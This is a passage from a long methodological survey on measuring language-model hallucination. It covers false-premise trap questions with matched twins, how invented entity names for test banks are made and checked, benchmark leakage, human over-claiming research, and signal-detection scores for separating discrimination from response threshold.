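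Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but reasoning models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false claims. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. This seems to fit the threshold account, in which a model has doubts but doesn't act on them. But the researchers didn't ask the models how confident they were in their final answers, so the study can't show whether the models would have reported that doubt. They also used one of the tested models, GPT-OSS 20B, to classify the responses, although its classifications agreed well with those of humans and a second model.

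Developers now publish false-premise results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's "honesty rate" on false premises as 80.0%, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. The card's chart was labelled "Dishonesty rate", which would reverse the ranking, but a LessWrong post, *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card...*, notes that the title and context suggest a labelling mistake. To interpret such a rate, a tester also needs to know how often each model objects to true premises.

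### Wrong answers from models that can give the right one

A trap question is most informative when the model can answer correctly with the trap removed. Two research groups have proposed ways to establish that it can, with very different standards.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded each question that a model got wrong and tried different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion, a term they borrowed from research on the Moses question but use much more broadly. If no version produced the right answer, they called the error a confabulation if the model never expressed doubt, and "expressed uncertainty" if it did so at least once.

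The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and on questions from SimpleQA. The labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. The second row shows the results with an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

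The invitation turned most confabulations into expressed uncertainty. These models could apparently express doubt about many of their errors but rarely did so without being asked, as the threshold account predicts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single "I don't know" in any version changes the label.

The semantic-illusion label is generous in the same way. For half of these questions, Gemma answered at most 17% of the 30 rewordings correctly and Llama at most 13%, which is far from reliable. Some of these correct answers could be luck. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time has a 79% chance of at least one correct guess in 30 independent attempts (1 − 0.95³⁰).

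In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard. They kept only the questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put a short introduction before each one, such as a child asking for help with a school project or a student called Bob answering test questions. The models then answered some of them incorrectly. The researchers measured certainty from the models' internal probabilities and from how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. For each test, they set the certainty cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Certainty was above the cut-off for between 10% and 40% of the errors.

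These confident errors overlapped more than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the two introductions shared 27% of their high-certainty errors by one measure, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The results are a problem for the threshold account, which predicts lower confidence in wrong answers. But the models were small, and for one of them the cut-off was only 50%. The introduction about Bob also said that guessing was better than not answering and that he needed only half marks to pass, so the model may have been imitating a weak student.

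A follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models really had the knowledge. The researchers altered the models' internal activity in a way that should help only if the right answer was already stored. This reduced errors by up to 22% on questions the models had shown they could answer, and by less than 8% on the others. Errors made with high certainty despite knowledge were again common, at 9% to 43%.

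### Writing traps and their twins

Every trap needs a twin, a matching question without the trap, because otherwise a wrong answer could be due to ignorance. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs and gets both questions right in 45 pairs, both wrong in 20, only the twin right in 30 and only the trap right in 5. Its accuracy is 75% on the twins and 50% on the traps, so the traps lower its accuracy by 25 percentage points. The 30 pairs with only the twin right are the most useful for testing self-assessment. If the model is less confident on those traps than on their twins, it has picked up some sign of the problem despite answering wrongly.

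The tester can pair a changed-detail trap with an ordinary question about the same fact, as in the Noah's ark example. This isn't possible for popular-error traps, so the tester has to find a similar question whose popular answer is correct and check that its subject is about equally well known. The tester should also ask for confidence in the same words each time. Meyer and colleagues found that switching between equivalent ways of asking changed between 4% and 9% of confidence scores by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference in confidence within a single pair means little.

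The question writer should record the tempting answer in advance, then check in a pilot that it is a common wrong answer. If 25 of 40 people answer "Vancouver", the question is a trap. It is merely hard if their wrong answers are spread over eight cities. For two-option questions, Koriat's rule that 28 of 41 people must choose the same answer is a reasonable standard. The pilot should use people, or models other than the one under test, because choosing questions that a model has already failed makes it look more overconfident than it is.

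A shared wrong answer can also point to a bad question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In 28% of cases, every person who ran the test found that repeated runs agreed on a wrong answer. But a minority of the questions seemed ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, and some of the agreement came from the model's preference for certain option letters. The tester should therefore recheck the key whenever respondents agree on a "wrong" answer, and shuffle the options.

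A trap should depend on a fact, not on an unusual reading of the question. "How many months have 28 days?" is a poor item because "one" and "all of them" are both defensible. A question's untrapped twin can also be faulty. Speckmann and Unkelbach had to correct one about a prize awarded in Sweden for science and peace, because the Nobel Peace Prize is awarded in Norway. The expected answer to the original Moses question, two animals of each kind, is also open to dispute, because Genesis also has Noah take seven of each clean animal, or seven pairs in some translations. Asking where the ark came to rest avoids this problem.

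### Compliance and careless reading

One objection is that traps don't measure self-assessment at all. A person who answers "two" may have noticed the mistake and politely ignored it, or may not have read carefully. A model trained to be helpful could also answer the question the user seems to have meant. Its 95% confidence in "Ararat" would then be reasonable, and the scoring rule should count "Ararat, though the ark was Noah's" as a good response.

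In people, neither explanation accounts for most of the effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered "can't say" as an option beside every question, so that pointing out a mistake was never impolite. Students still chose the tempting answer to 49% of the altered questions. In an online version with 200 people, the rate was 54%, and it fell only to 52% when the researchers excluded questions on which the person lacked the relevant fact. Students did slightly better when they gained or lost 30 cents per question, giving the tempting answer to 8.1 of 20 altered questions, compared with 9.6 when no money was at stake.

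A tester can examine a model's wrong answer with three follow-up questions, each asked in a new conversation or a separate copy of the original. To check whether the model knows the fact, the tester can ask in a new conversation, "In the Bible, whose ark came to rest on the mountains of Ararat?" To check whether it read the question correctly, the tester can ask straight after the wrong answer, "Whose ark did my question mention?" The tester can also repeat the trap question with a warning that some questions contain a mistake. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used such a warning with ChatGPT and told it to answer "wrong" to any faulty question.

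| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model can't name Noah in the new conversation | It lacks the fact, so the item isn't a trap for this model |
| It can name Noah, but reports that the question mentioned Noah | It misread the question |
| It can name Noah and reports that the question mentioned Moses, then rejects the question after the warning | It was complying, or it checks premises only when prompted |
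| It can name Noah and reports that the question mentioned Moses, but still answers "Ararat" after the warning | It fails to check the premise even when prompted |

The warning can't fully show whether a model was complying or failing to check, because it both permits the model to object and prompts it to look for mistakes. The result is more informative when the warned model still accepts the error, since a model with permission to object has little reason to go along with it. The tester also has to include the warning with the untrapped twins. If a warned model rejects 18 of 20 traps but also 15 of their 20 twins, it is mostly objecting whether or not the question contains a mistake.

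## How are questions about things that do not exist written and checked?

A tester can look up the answer to a trap question, such as the capital of British Columbia, but no reference book confirms that nothing has the name used in a fabricated-entity item. Most of the work on these items therefore goes into inventing names that look real and searching for signs that somebody already uses them.

### From category to control

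The tester first chooses a category with many little-known members, such as rodeo halls of fame, village festivals or rock bands, which nobody could list in full. Countries are a poor choice because there are only about 200 and complete lists of them are common in training data, so a model could reject an invented country just because it isn't on the list. The most convenient categories, such as plant species and licensed medicines, also have a public register to check names against.

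The tester next chooses a name, such as "Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame", that follows the pattern of real halls of fame and changes only one word. The tester then searches for the full name, for "Ostrell" alone, and for similar spellings and likely translations. Ostrell can be someone's surname, as long as nothing connects it to rodeo.

The question should ask for something that every member of the category has, such as a founding year, and the nonexistent thing should be its only false detail. "When did the Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame move from Reno to Las Vegas?" also assumes a move, which a model could doubt without doubting that the hall exists. Each name also needs a direct question ("Does the Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame exist?"), because the presupposition account predicts different responses when a question assumes the thing exists and when it asks whether it does.

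The last step is to find a real but obscure entity to use as a control. The Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame matches the Ostrell hall in form and topic, but its name is more familiar because "Idaho" is a common word in any model's training data. A real hall named after a small town would be a closer match.

If the invented names in a test sound odder than the real ones, a model can seem to tell them apart just by rejecting every odd-sounding name and accepting all others. Suppose 80 of 100 invented names sound odd, but only 10 of 100 real ones do. The model then rejects 80 invented names and only 10 real ones. If the tester matches the two sets so that 45 names in each sound odd, the same model rejects 45 of each and shows no ability to tell them apart.

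### Three ways to make a name

The easiest way to produce many names for things that do not exist is to recombine parts of real names. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) made 62,411 such names from 17 sources of real names. It distinguishes terms, such as "nuclear chemistry", from entities, such as a particular festival or battle.

To make a term, their program splits the words of real terms at common prefixes and suffixes, then joins the front of one word to the end of another, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". The program then takes a real term of up to four words and replaces its first or last half with real or blended words from the same source. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

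To make an entity, the program finds a two- or three-word sequence that recurs within a category, such as "Battle for" among historical events. It then adds a less common word or phrase from the same category to make a name like "Battle for Wagner". The result is 36,901 terms, over three-quarters of them from a single medical source, and 25,510 entities, according to the table of sources. The paper's text gives 25,890 entities, but only the lower figure fits the total.

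The program cannot check whether the parts belong together. Some of the names it produces are convincing ("Dock Hill miners' strike"), but others are ungrammatical ("Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital") or contradictory ("triathlon at the Shooting Championships"). Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate a sample of these names, mixed with rare real ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

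| Type | Rating | Invented | Rare real | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 |
| Terms | Specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 |
| Entities | Plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| Entities | Specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and Jung and Gonen conclude that the invented names are about as plausible as the real ones. But they compared the invented names with only 10 rare terms and 12 rare entities, too few to detect any but a large difference. The two raters also agreed on the plausibility of terms barely more often than they would by chance. The ratings therefore don't establish that the invented names are as plausible as the real ones, and the invented entities probably look less real.

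A second method is to ask a language model to invent names. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used both this method and recombination. It mixed the words of real animal, plant, bacteria and medicine names to make 8,000 new ones. For another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, two models proposed names and a third combined them. It used three models because a model often recognized that a name it had invented wasn't real.

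All 13 models tested accepted the recombined names more often than the model-invented ones, at average rates of 58% and 24%. GPT-4o's rates were 66% and 19%. (One passage of the paper reverses this comparison, but the results table supports the order given here.) The gap doesn't prove that recombined names are more convincing, because the two sets also cover different topics. A made-up Latin species name may be harder to doubt than a made-up bookshop, regardless of how the names were produced.

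*HalluLens* also shows why each topic needs control questions about things that exist. Google's Gemma models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented. If the test had included only invented medicines, the models would have seemed excellent at telling them from real ones.

A model asked to invent a name can easily return one from its training data. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) used GPT-5.1 to invent experts, historical documents and technical concepts. One of the experts, "Professor Eleanor Vance", has the same name as the main character in Shirley Jackson's novel *The Haunting of Hill House*.

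The third method is to write names by hand. It's slow, but a writer can match each name to its control and make sure the name's parts belong together.

| Method | Example | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombining real names | "Battle for Wagner" | Thousands of names from a repeatable procedure | Nonsense, or a phrase that describes something real |
| Asking a model | "Professor Eleanor Vance" | Natural-sounding names in any category | Names from the model's training data |
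| Writing by hand | "Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame" | Close fit with a real control | Few names, often in one person's style |

For a bank of a few hundred items, a sensible compromise is to generate many candidates with a program and have a person choose and edit the best. Using more than one method also makes the results less likely to depend on the style of one set of names.

### Checking that nobody uses the name

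Jung and Gonen searched for every candidate name in Dolma, a public collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, books, code and encyclopaedia articles. They tried four capitalisations of each name and discarded the name if they found even one exact match.

This search covers far more text than a person could, but it looks only for exact matches. "Battle for Wagner" passed the check, although Union troops attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina twice in July 1863. A model that answers "1863" has identified a real battle under a slightly different name, but the scoring could count that as a hallucination. "Levamisole dermatitis" also passed. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor could use the phrase and be understood.

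The Dolma collection also ends in 2023, so it misses anything named later. A name missing from Dolma may still appear in the private training data of other models. Jung and Gonen included OLMo-7B in some comparisons because its developers trained it on Dolma. For that model, a name with no matches in Dolma was absent from the main training text.

Other checks also have gaps. Bang and colleagues compared their species names with a database of over 145,000 records, but biologists have described well over a million species. They checked the model-invented names with a web search. One was a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which is also the name of a real theatre and library in Chester, England. The item is specifically about Hong Kong, so a search for the name alone would mislead in either direction. Baxi checked each invention personally and with Google Scholar, which is a poor way to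 find people who haven't published.

Confirming that a person doesn't exist is especially hard. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a question about a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay by a Dr Yamamoto. The question has an answer only if the study exists, and the wording doesn't show whether it does. Yamamoto is such a common surname that a tester could never be sure there's no such researcher. An unusual full name with a named institution is easier to check, though it may also sound more artificial.

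If only 1% of the names in PhantomBench refer to something real, about 620 items have the wrong answer key. Even in a bank of 100 names, each with a 2% chance of being real, the chance of at least one mistake is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

A tester can reduce these errors by searching for the meaning of a name as well as its exact wording. One way is to ask two specialists what they think the name means. If both describe the same real thing, the tester should drop the item, even if no search has found the phrase. Each item's record should include the searches, the date, and any near matches that the tester judged harmless.

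### How models responded to PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on all the names. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of responses that treated the invented thing as real instead of abstaining. For the existence question, a response counts as a hallucination if it says the thing exists.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
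| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

On average, the models accepted a name about twice as often when asked what it meant as when asked whether it existed. The presupposition account predicts this gap. Gemma 3 raises both averages, but the gap remains without it (22.8% against 10.2%).

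But the account predicts the same for questions about when something began, yet Llama 3.1 gave far fewer false answers to those than to the direct question. The type of answer also seems to matter. A model can guess what "urodynamic carotid stenosis" means from its parts, but the parts don't suggest a date. Jung and Gonen offer a similar explanation. Questions about a term's uses or related concepts also produced more hallucinations than questions about dates and places.

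The scoring may also explain part of Llama's low rate. It counts "I don't know when that began" as an abstention, so a low rate on date questions doesn't mean that the model rejected the names. Jung and Gonen read 64 of the abstentions and found false information about related topics in 11.

Larger models didn't consistently hallucinate less. On a subset of 1,200 entities, Qwen 3's hallucination rate, averaged over the four questions, fell from 27.5% at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.9% at 14 billion, then rose to 27.0% at 32 billion. Llama's rate was 5.1% at 8 billion parameters and 21.0% at 70 billion.

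Reasoning models mostly did well on the direct question and badly on the others. With little reasoning, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B classified only 4.1% of the terms in another subset as existing, but gave a place of origin for 72.7%. With a medium amount of reasoning, the place-of-origin rate fell to 43.9%, but that counts only the quarter of responses that reached an answer before the length limit. Had the rest finished, the rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 86%, so the fall isn't good evidence that more reasoning helps.

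Specialized training had mixed effects when the invented terms came from the model's own field:

| Field | General model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

The study's only proprietary models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025 and older than the Gemini 3 series. Asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that 2.8% of the invented terms and 29.3% of the invented entities existed. Its error rate for entities was no lower on the direct question than on the question about meaning (28.6%), so these errors don't fit the presupposition account. Newer models may behave differently on both types of name.

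### Can invented names stand in for rare real ones?

Questions about rare real things are hard to write in bulk because someone has to find and check each answer. Jung and Gonen argue that testers can use invented names instead to learn how models handle rare concepts. They calculated how often eight models abstained on four types of question, each asked about terms and about entities. Across the 64 combinations, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare real ones (at most 15 matches in Dolma), but at only 0.322 with abstention on common ones (at least 500 matches).

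Models' average abstention rates on invented names and on rare real names can be highly correlated just because some models abstain more readily than others. If three models abstain on 20%, 50% and 80% of invented names and on 10%, 40% and 70% of rare real names, the correlation is perfect. It would be perfect even if each model abstained on invented names that sounded odd and on rare names that were unusually long. The averages don't show that the same features of a name lead to abstention in both sets, or that a result for one invented name predicts the result for a similar real one.

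The 64 combinations also come from only eight models, so they aren't 64 independent pieces of evidence. The correlation for common concepts may be weak partly because most of the models rarely abstained on those, so their abstention rates fell in a narrow range.

A better test would pair each invented name with a rare real one of the same category, length and apparent familiarity. If invented names are a good substitute for real ones, a model that abstains on one name in a pair should be more likely to abstain on the other than it is to abstain overall.

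The claim may still be useful for limited purposes, such as predicting which models will make up facts about obscure topics. But questions about real concepts are still needed as controls. In Jung and Gonen's own results, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest hallucination rates of the six main models, but they also tended to abstain more on common real concepts.

### Names and mixtures that distort the result

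An obviously invented name makes a question easier, as Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* when they tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They asked it 30 questions about names that sound invented, such as "What is the capital of Karvistan?", and 30 about more plausible names, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" The model refused 40% of the first group and 13% of the second. The difference is only eight questions, and the groups also differ in what they ask about. Still, a test full of names like Karvistan would probably make this model look more cautious than it is.

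Galeone and colleagues also measured the length of the vector (the list of numbers) that represents a name before the model has processed the question. This measurement alone separated their invented names from real ones with 83% accuracy. Because the model had not yet reasoned about the question, the invented names must have looked different on the surface.

Their real controls include things whose names sound invented, such as Vanuatu, a useful type that other banks lack. The model got six of these 10 questions right and refused none. It answered all 20 "obscure" controls correctly, so they can't show how it treats real names it doesn't know. One was about the capital of Nauru, which has no official capital. Testers need to try their controls on other models first and check the answers as carefully as they check the invented names.

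A tester can check a whole question bank for giveaways by training a simple classifier to separate invented names from real ones without seeing the questions. Accuracy near 50% on names it wasn't trained on suggests that the invented names resemble the real ones. If accuracy is 85%, a language model could do well by reacting to spelling, just as it could do well on Kazei's recent questions by reacting to dates. People can also help by guessing which names in a shuffled list are real.

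Mixing questions about invented things with other unanswerable questions can also hide how often a model accepts the invented things as real. Mason and Anand wrote 100 questions with answers and 100 without, and the second group combined invented people, fictional diseases, made-up citations and future events. A future event may happen, and the right response is that nobody can know the details yet. A model can learn to be careful about the future and still treat every invented disease as real. Suppose a bank contains 25 questions of each of these four types, and a model declines all 25 about the future but only five of each other type. It declines 40% of the questions overall but only 20% of those about invented things.

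One of Mason and Anand's results shows how pooling can hide a reversal. They measured how uncertain four models were about each word or word piece as they wrote their answers. Across all the questions, high uncertainty was a fairly good sign of fabrication (in about 76% of pairs, where 50% is chance). But the models were more certain when making up a citation than when giving a real one, so a tester who reports only the pooled figure would recommend a signal that fails on citations.

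In the Drill-Down and Fabricate Test, Baxi had GPT-5.1 question nine models about eight real concepts, such as natural selection. The fourth of its five questions introduced an invented expert or claim and asked for comment. This is realistic, since people often meet false information in the middle of a sensible discussion. But as Baxi acknowledges, a model that discusses an invented professor's argument may be going along with the question without believing she exists. He also didn't control how convincing the inventions were. Running the same conversations with real but obscure scholars would show whether models treat the invented ones any differently.

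The test's overall score is also a poor measure of how well models reject inventions. Baxi reports that accuracy on the fourth question strongly predicts the score, but the correlation is negative (−0.817), so models that handled the invention more accurately tended to score lower. This is possibly because the formula divides by a sum that includes a measure of factual accuracy, so higher accuracy can reduce the score. Testers who use this design should separately report how often models reject the invention.

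### How a name stops being fabricated

A name that passes every check can still become unusable later if a company adopts it or a novelist gives it to a character. Publishing the bank creates a more predictable problem because it puts the names online, often beside a statement that they don't exist. A model trained on that text may reject the names from memory. A model with web search may find the bank itself, so the tester should turn search off or report those results separately. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps chat assistants abstain, probably because it finds nothing, but it would find something once the names were published.

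The worst case is a fiction that other sources repeat as fact. In 2024 the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania to test whether chatbots would present it as real. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) dates the first two blog posts about it to 15 March 2024. Two preprints (papers released without peer review) followed on 26 April and 6 May, with a fictitious lead author and thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". Smithsonian Magazine reports that Microsoft's Copilot was already referring to the disease in April. The host of Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* said that people who asked several popular chatbots about sore, itchy eyes might have been told about the disease.

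Copilot can search the web, so its early response doesn't show that bixonimania had entered any model's training data. But once the posts were online, a model that described the disease was repeating a false source rather than inventing an answer. A question about bixonimania then tested whether the model could judge sources, not whether it recognized a gap in its knowledge.

The best reply to a question about bixonimania has also changed. In February 2024, it was "I know of no such disease." The preprint server has since taken the papers down, and bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page. A better reply today is that bixonimania is a hoax from 2024, which a model can learn as a fact. The item has therefore become a false-premise question about a real hoax. To avoid this problem, testers should never post their invented terms online, and they should move any name with a public history to another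 part of the question bank.

The simplest way to keep publication from spoiling the test is to generate new names for each round. Bang and colleagues publish their method but create new names each time, and the ranking of models stayed consistent across three sets of model-invented names. However, a developer who trains a model on thousands of names from the same program may teach it to recognize their style. Including some names written by people would help to reveal this, because such a model would reject the program's names much more often than the others.

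Testers can measure leakage by holding back part of the bank. They might write 400 names, publish a random half and keep the rest private. The table gives invented results for a model trained before publication and one trained after it.

| Model | Rejects published names | Rejects private names |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 60% | 60% |
| Trained after publication | 90% | 65% |

The newer model may be slightly better at rejecting unfamiliar names, but most of its apparent improvement comes from having seen the published names. With 200 names in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of about 10 points, so a gap of 25 is good evidence of leakage. The real controls need the same random split, because a model may also have learned their published answers.

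Sending a private name to a company's model puts it on that company's servers, so the tester should use accounts whose terms exclude training and test the most sensitive names only on models that run locally. Before each round, the tester should repeat the searches and remove any name that has gained a real use. If a name turns out to have been real all along, the tester should also correct the earlier results, since a model that accepted it may have been right.

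## Does rejecting an invented name show self-knowledge?

A model can get full marks on fabricated-entity items by rejecting every unfamiliar name, which is why a bank also needs obscure real controls.

A model that replies "I don't know of an Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame" is describing its own knowledge, and the reply could be true even if the hall existed. "There is no Ostrell Rodeo Hall of Fame" is a claim about the world. The model's ignorance supports that claim only if the model would have heard of such a place had it existed, which is a fair assumption for a country but not for a small-town hall of fame.

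### Over-claiming in people

Psychologists call it over-claiming when people say they know products, authors or ideas that don't exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) traces the term to a 1972 consumer survey by Phillips and Clancy, who asked people how familiar they were with invented items. A list of only invented items shows how readily people claim knowledge but not how much they have. In 1992, Stanovich and Cunningham listed equal numbers of real and invented authors. They subtracted the share of invented authors a person claimed to know from the share of real ones.

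Paulhus and colleagues developed this idea into a questionnaire with 150 items in ten categories, such as fine arts, physical sciences and consumer products. Three of the 15 items in each category are invented, and these are called foils. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). In the first main study, 137 students rated 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils above 0.

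The researchers used these ratings to calculate how well each student separated real items from foils, and how readily the student claimed to know items of either kind. The first score was linked to IQ test results (a standardized coefficient of 0.52), and the second to narcissism (0.35). The first had no significant link to narcissism, so the two scores seem to measure different things.

In another study, with 239 students, some read a warning that the list contained items that don't exist, and the others read only that some items were very difficult. The warned students claimed to know less. With or without the warning, narcissistic students claimed to know more than the others, by about the same margin. They were also more likely to say they had seen the warning, whether or not they had.

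Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who rated their financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim to know nonexistent financial concepts, whatever their actual knowledge. In one experiment, 100 people rated their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of them invented, such as "pre-rated stocks" (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). The researchers also warned 49 people that some biology terms were made up, but the self-declared experts among them were still more likely to claim to know the fake ones, which suggests that they were not just trying to impress. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), the same three researchers report that real expertise makes over-claiming less likely.

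In another experiment, people who first took an easy quiz about famous American cities felt more knowledgeable about geography than people who took a hard quiz or none. They were also more likely to claim to know nonexistent places such as Cashmere, Oregon, though a few may have been thinking of the real Cashmere in Washington state. The easy quiz may have made people worse at telling real places from invented ones, or more willing to claim to know any place. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the real places, such as Philadelphia, were so famous that all three groups recognized them.

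A tester could adapt this experiment for models by asking either ten easy or ten hard geography questions, then asking about invented towns and obscure real ones. If the model claims to know more towns of both kinds after the easy questions, they have probably lowered its threshold for claiming knowledge. If it claims to know more invented towns but no more real ones, it has become worse at telling them apart.

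Researchers have used the same method with invented words. *Vocabulary overclaiming* points out two weaknesses in the method. The choice of invented words affects how often people claim to know them, and a person who claims to know a real word may be bluffing. The study therefore added an objective test of whether people knew the words.

### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Paulhus and colleagues took their two scores from signal detection theory, which also works for models. Suppose a tester asks a model whether it knows each of 100 obscure real names and 100 invented ones. H is the share of real names it claims to know, and F is the share of invented ones. Two formulas turn these shares into a measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of the threshold, c:

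d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The theory assumes that every name seems familiar to some degree, that real names seem more familiar on average, and that the model claims to know a name when its familiarity exceeds a threshold. The distance between the averages for real and invented names is d′, in standard deviations. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between those averages is c, which is positive for a cautious model and negative for one that claims names readily. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign.)

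Suppose Model J claims 60% of the real names and 20% of the invented ones. Then z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.09 and c is 0.29. The table compares Model J with Model K, which claims more names, and Model L, which claims none.

| Model | Claims to know real names | Claims to know invented names | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.09 | 0.29 |
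| K | 90% | 58% | 32 points | 1.08 | −0.74 |
| L | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 | 2.58 |

Models J and K tell real names from invented ones almost equally well, and Model L doesn't tell them apart at all. The invented names alone don't show this, because L claims none of them and K claims almost three times as many as J. If an instruction to be cautious raised K's threshold until it claimed only 20% of the invented names, the theory predicts that it would still claim about 59% of the real ones, nearly the same as J. Subtracting the share of invented names claimed from the share of real names claimed, as Stanovich and Cunningham did, makes J look better than K because it doesn't fully correct for the threshold.

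Poor discrimination and a low threshold need different remedies. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes the same distinction for hallucination in general. Model K mainly needs a higher threshold, but raising the threshold wouldn't help a model with a d′ near zero.

Equal values of d′ mean equal discrimination only if familiarity varies as much among the real names as among the invented ones. It may vary more among the real names, since some appear on thousands of web pages and others on only a few. If so, d′ changes with the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends testing for unequal variation instead of assuming the variation is equal. A tester can do this by asking for familiarity ratings and calculating d′ at several cut-offs. Paulhus and colleagues used six cut-offs but averaged the results.

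Shares of 0% and 100% cause another problem, because their z values are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of names claimed and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. Model L's results in the table also use it, and it works there because the two sets of names are the same size. With 120 real names and 30 invented ones, as in the questionnaire, the same correction would give L a d′ of −0.50, as if it did worse than chance.

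Scores near the extremes are also unstable. If a model claims to know 60 of 100 real names, its corrected d′ is 2.42 if it also claims to know one of 100 invented names, and 2.83 if it claims to know none. Even in the middle of the range, d′ is uncertain by about 0.4 either way with 100 names of each kind, so small differences are a poor basis for ranking models.

The real names used as controls must be obscure enough that the model sometimes fails to recognize them. Otherwise, the test can't separate discrimination from bias. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem when it tested whether models could tell word pairs they had produced from word pairs they had been given. The models recognized nearly all of their own pairs, so both d′ and c depended only on how often they wrongly claimed to have produced the others. Using famous names as controls would have the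 same effect.

Even a well-measured d′ isn't the same as sensitivity, because a model could separate real names from invented ones well and still be unable to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

### Features that mark known names

Some models have internal signals that distinguish names they know from names they don't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

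Certain features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of entity. The researchers changed the strength of these features in the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. When they amplified the main "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every question about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. When they amplified the "known" feature, the model made up facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

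This shows that these models' abstentions come from more than a habit of refusing. But the features seem to detect unfamiliar names rather than nonexistent things. The researchers took their unknown entities from Wikidata, a database of real entities. The "unknown" feature was also active on "Michael Joordan", although misspelling his name doesn't change what a model knows about Michael Jordan. A model that relied on this feature would abstain for the same reason on an invented hall of fame and an obscure real one.

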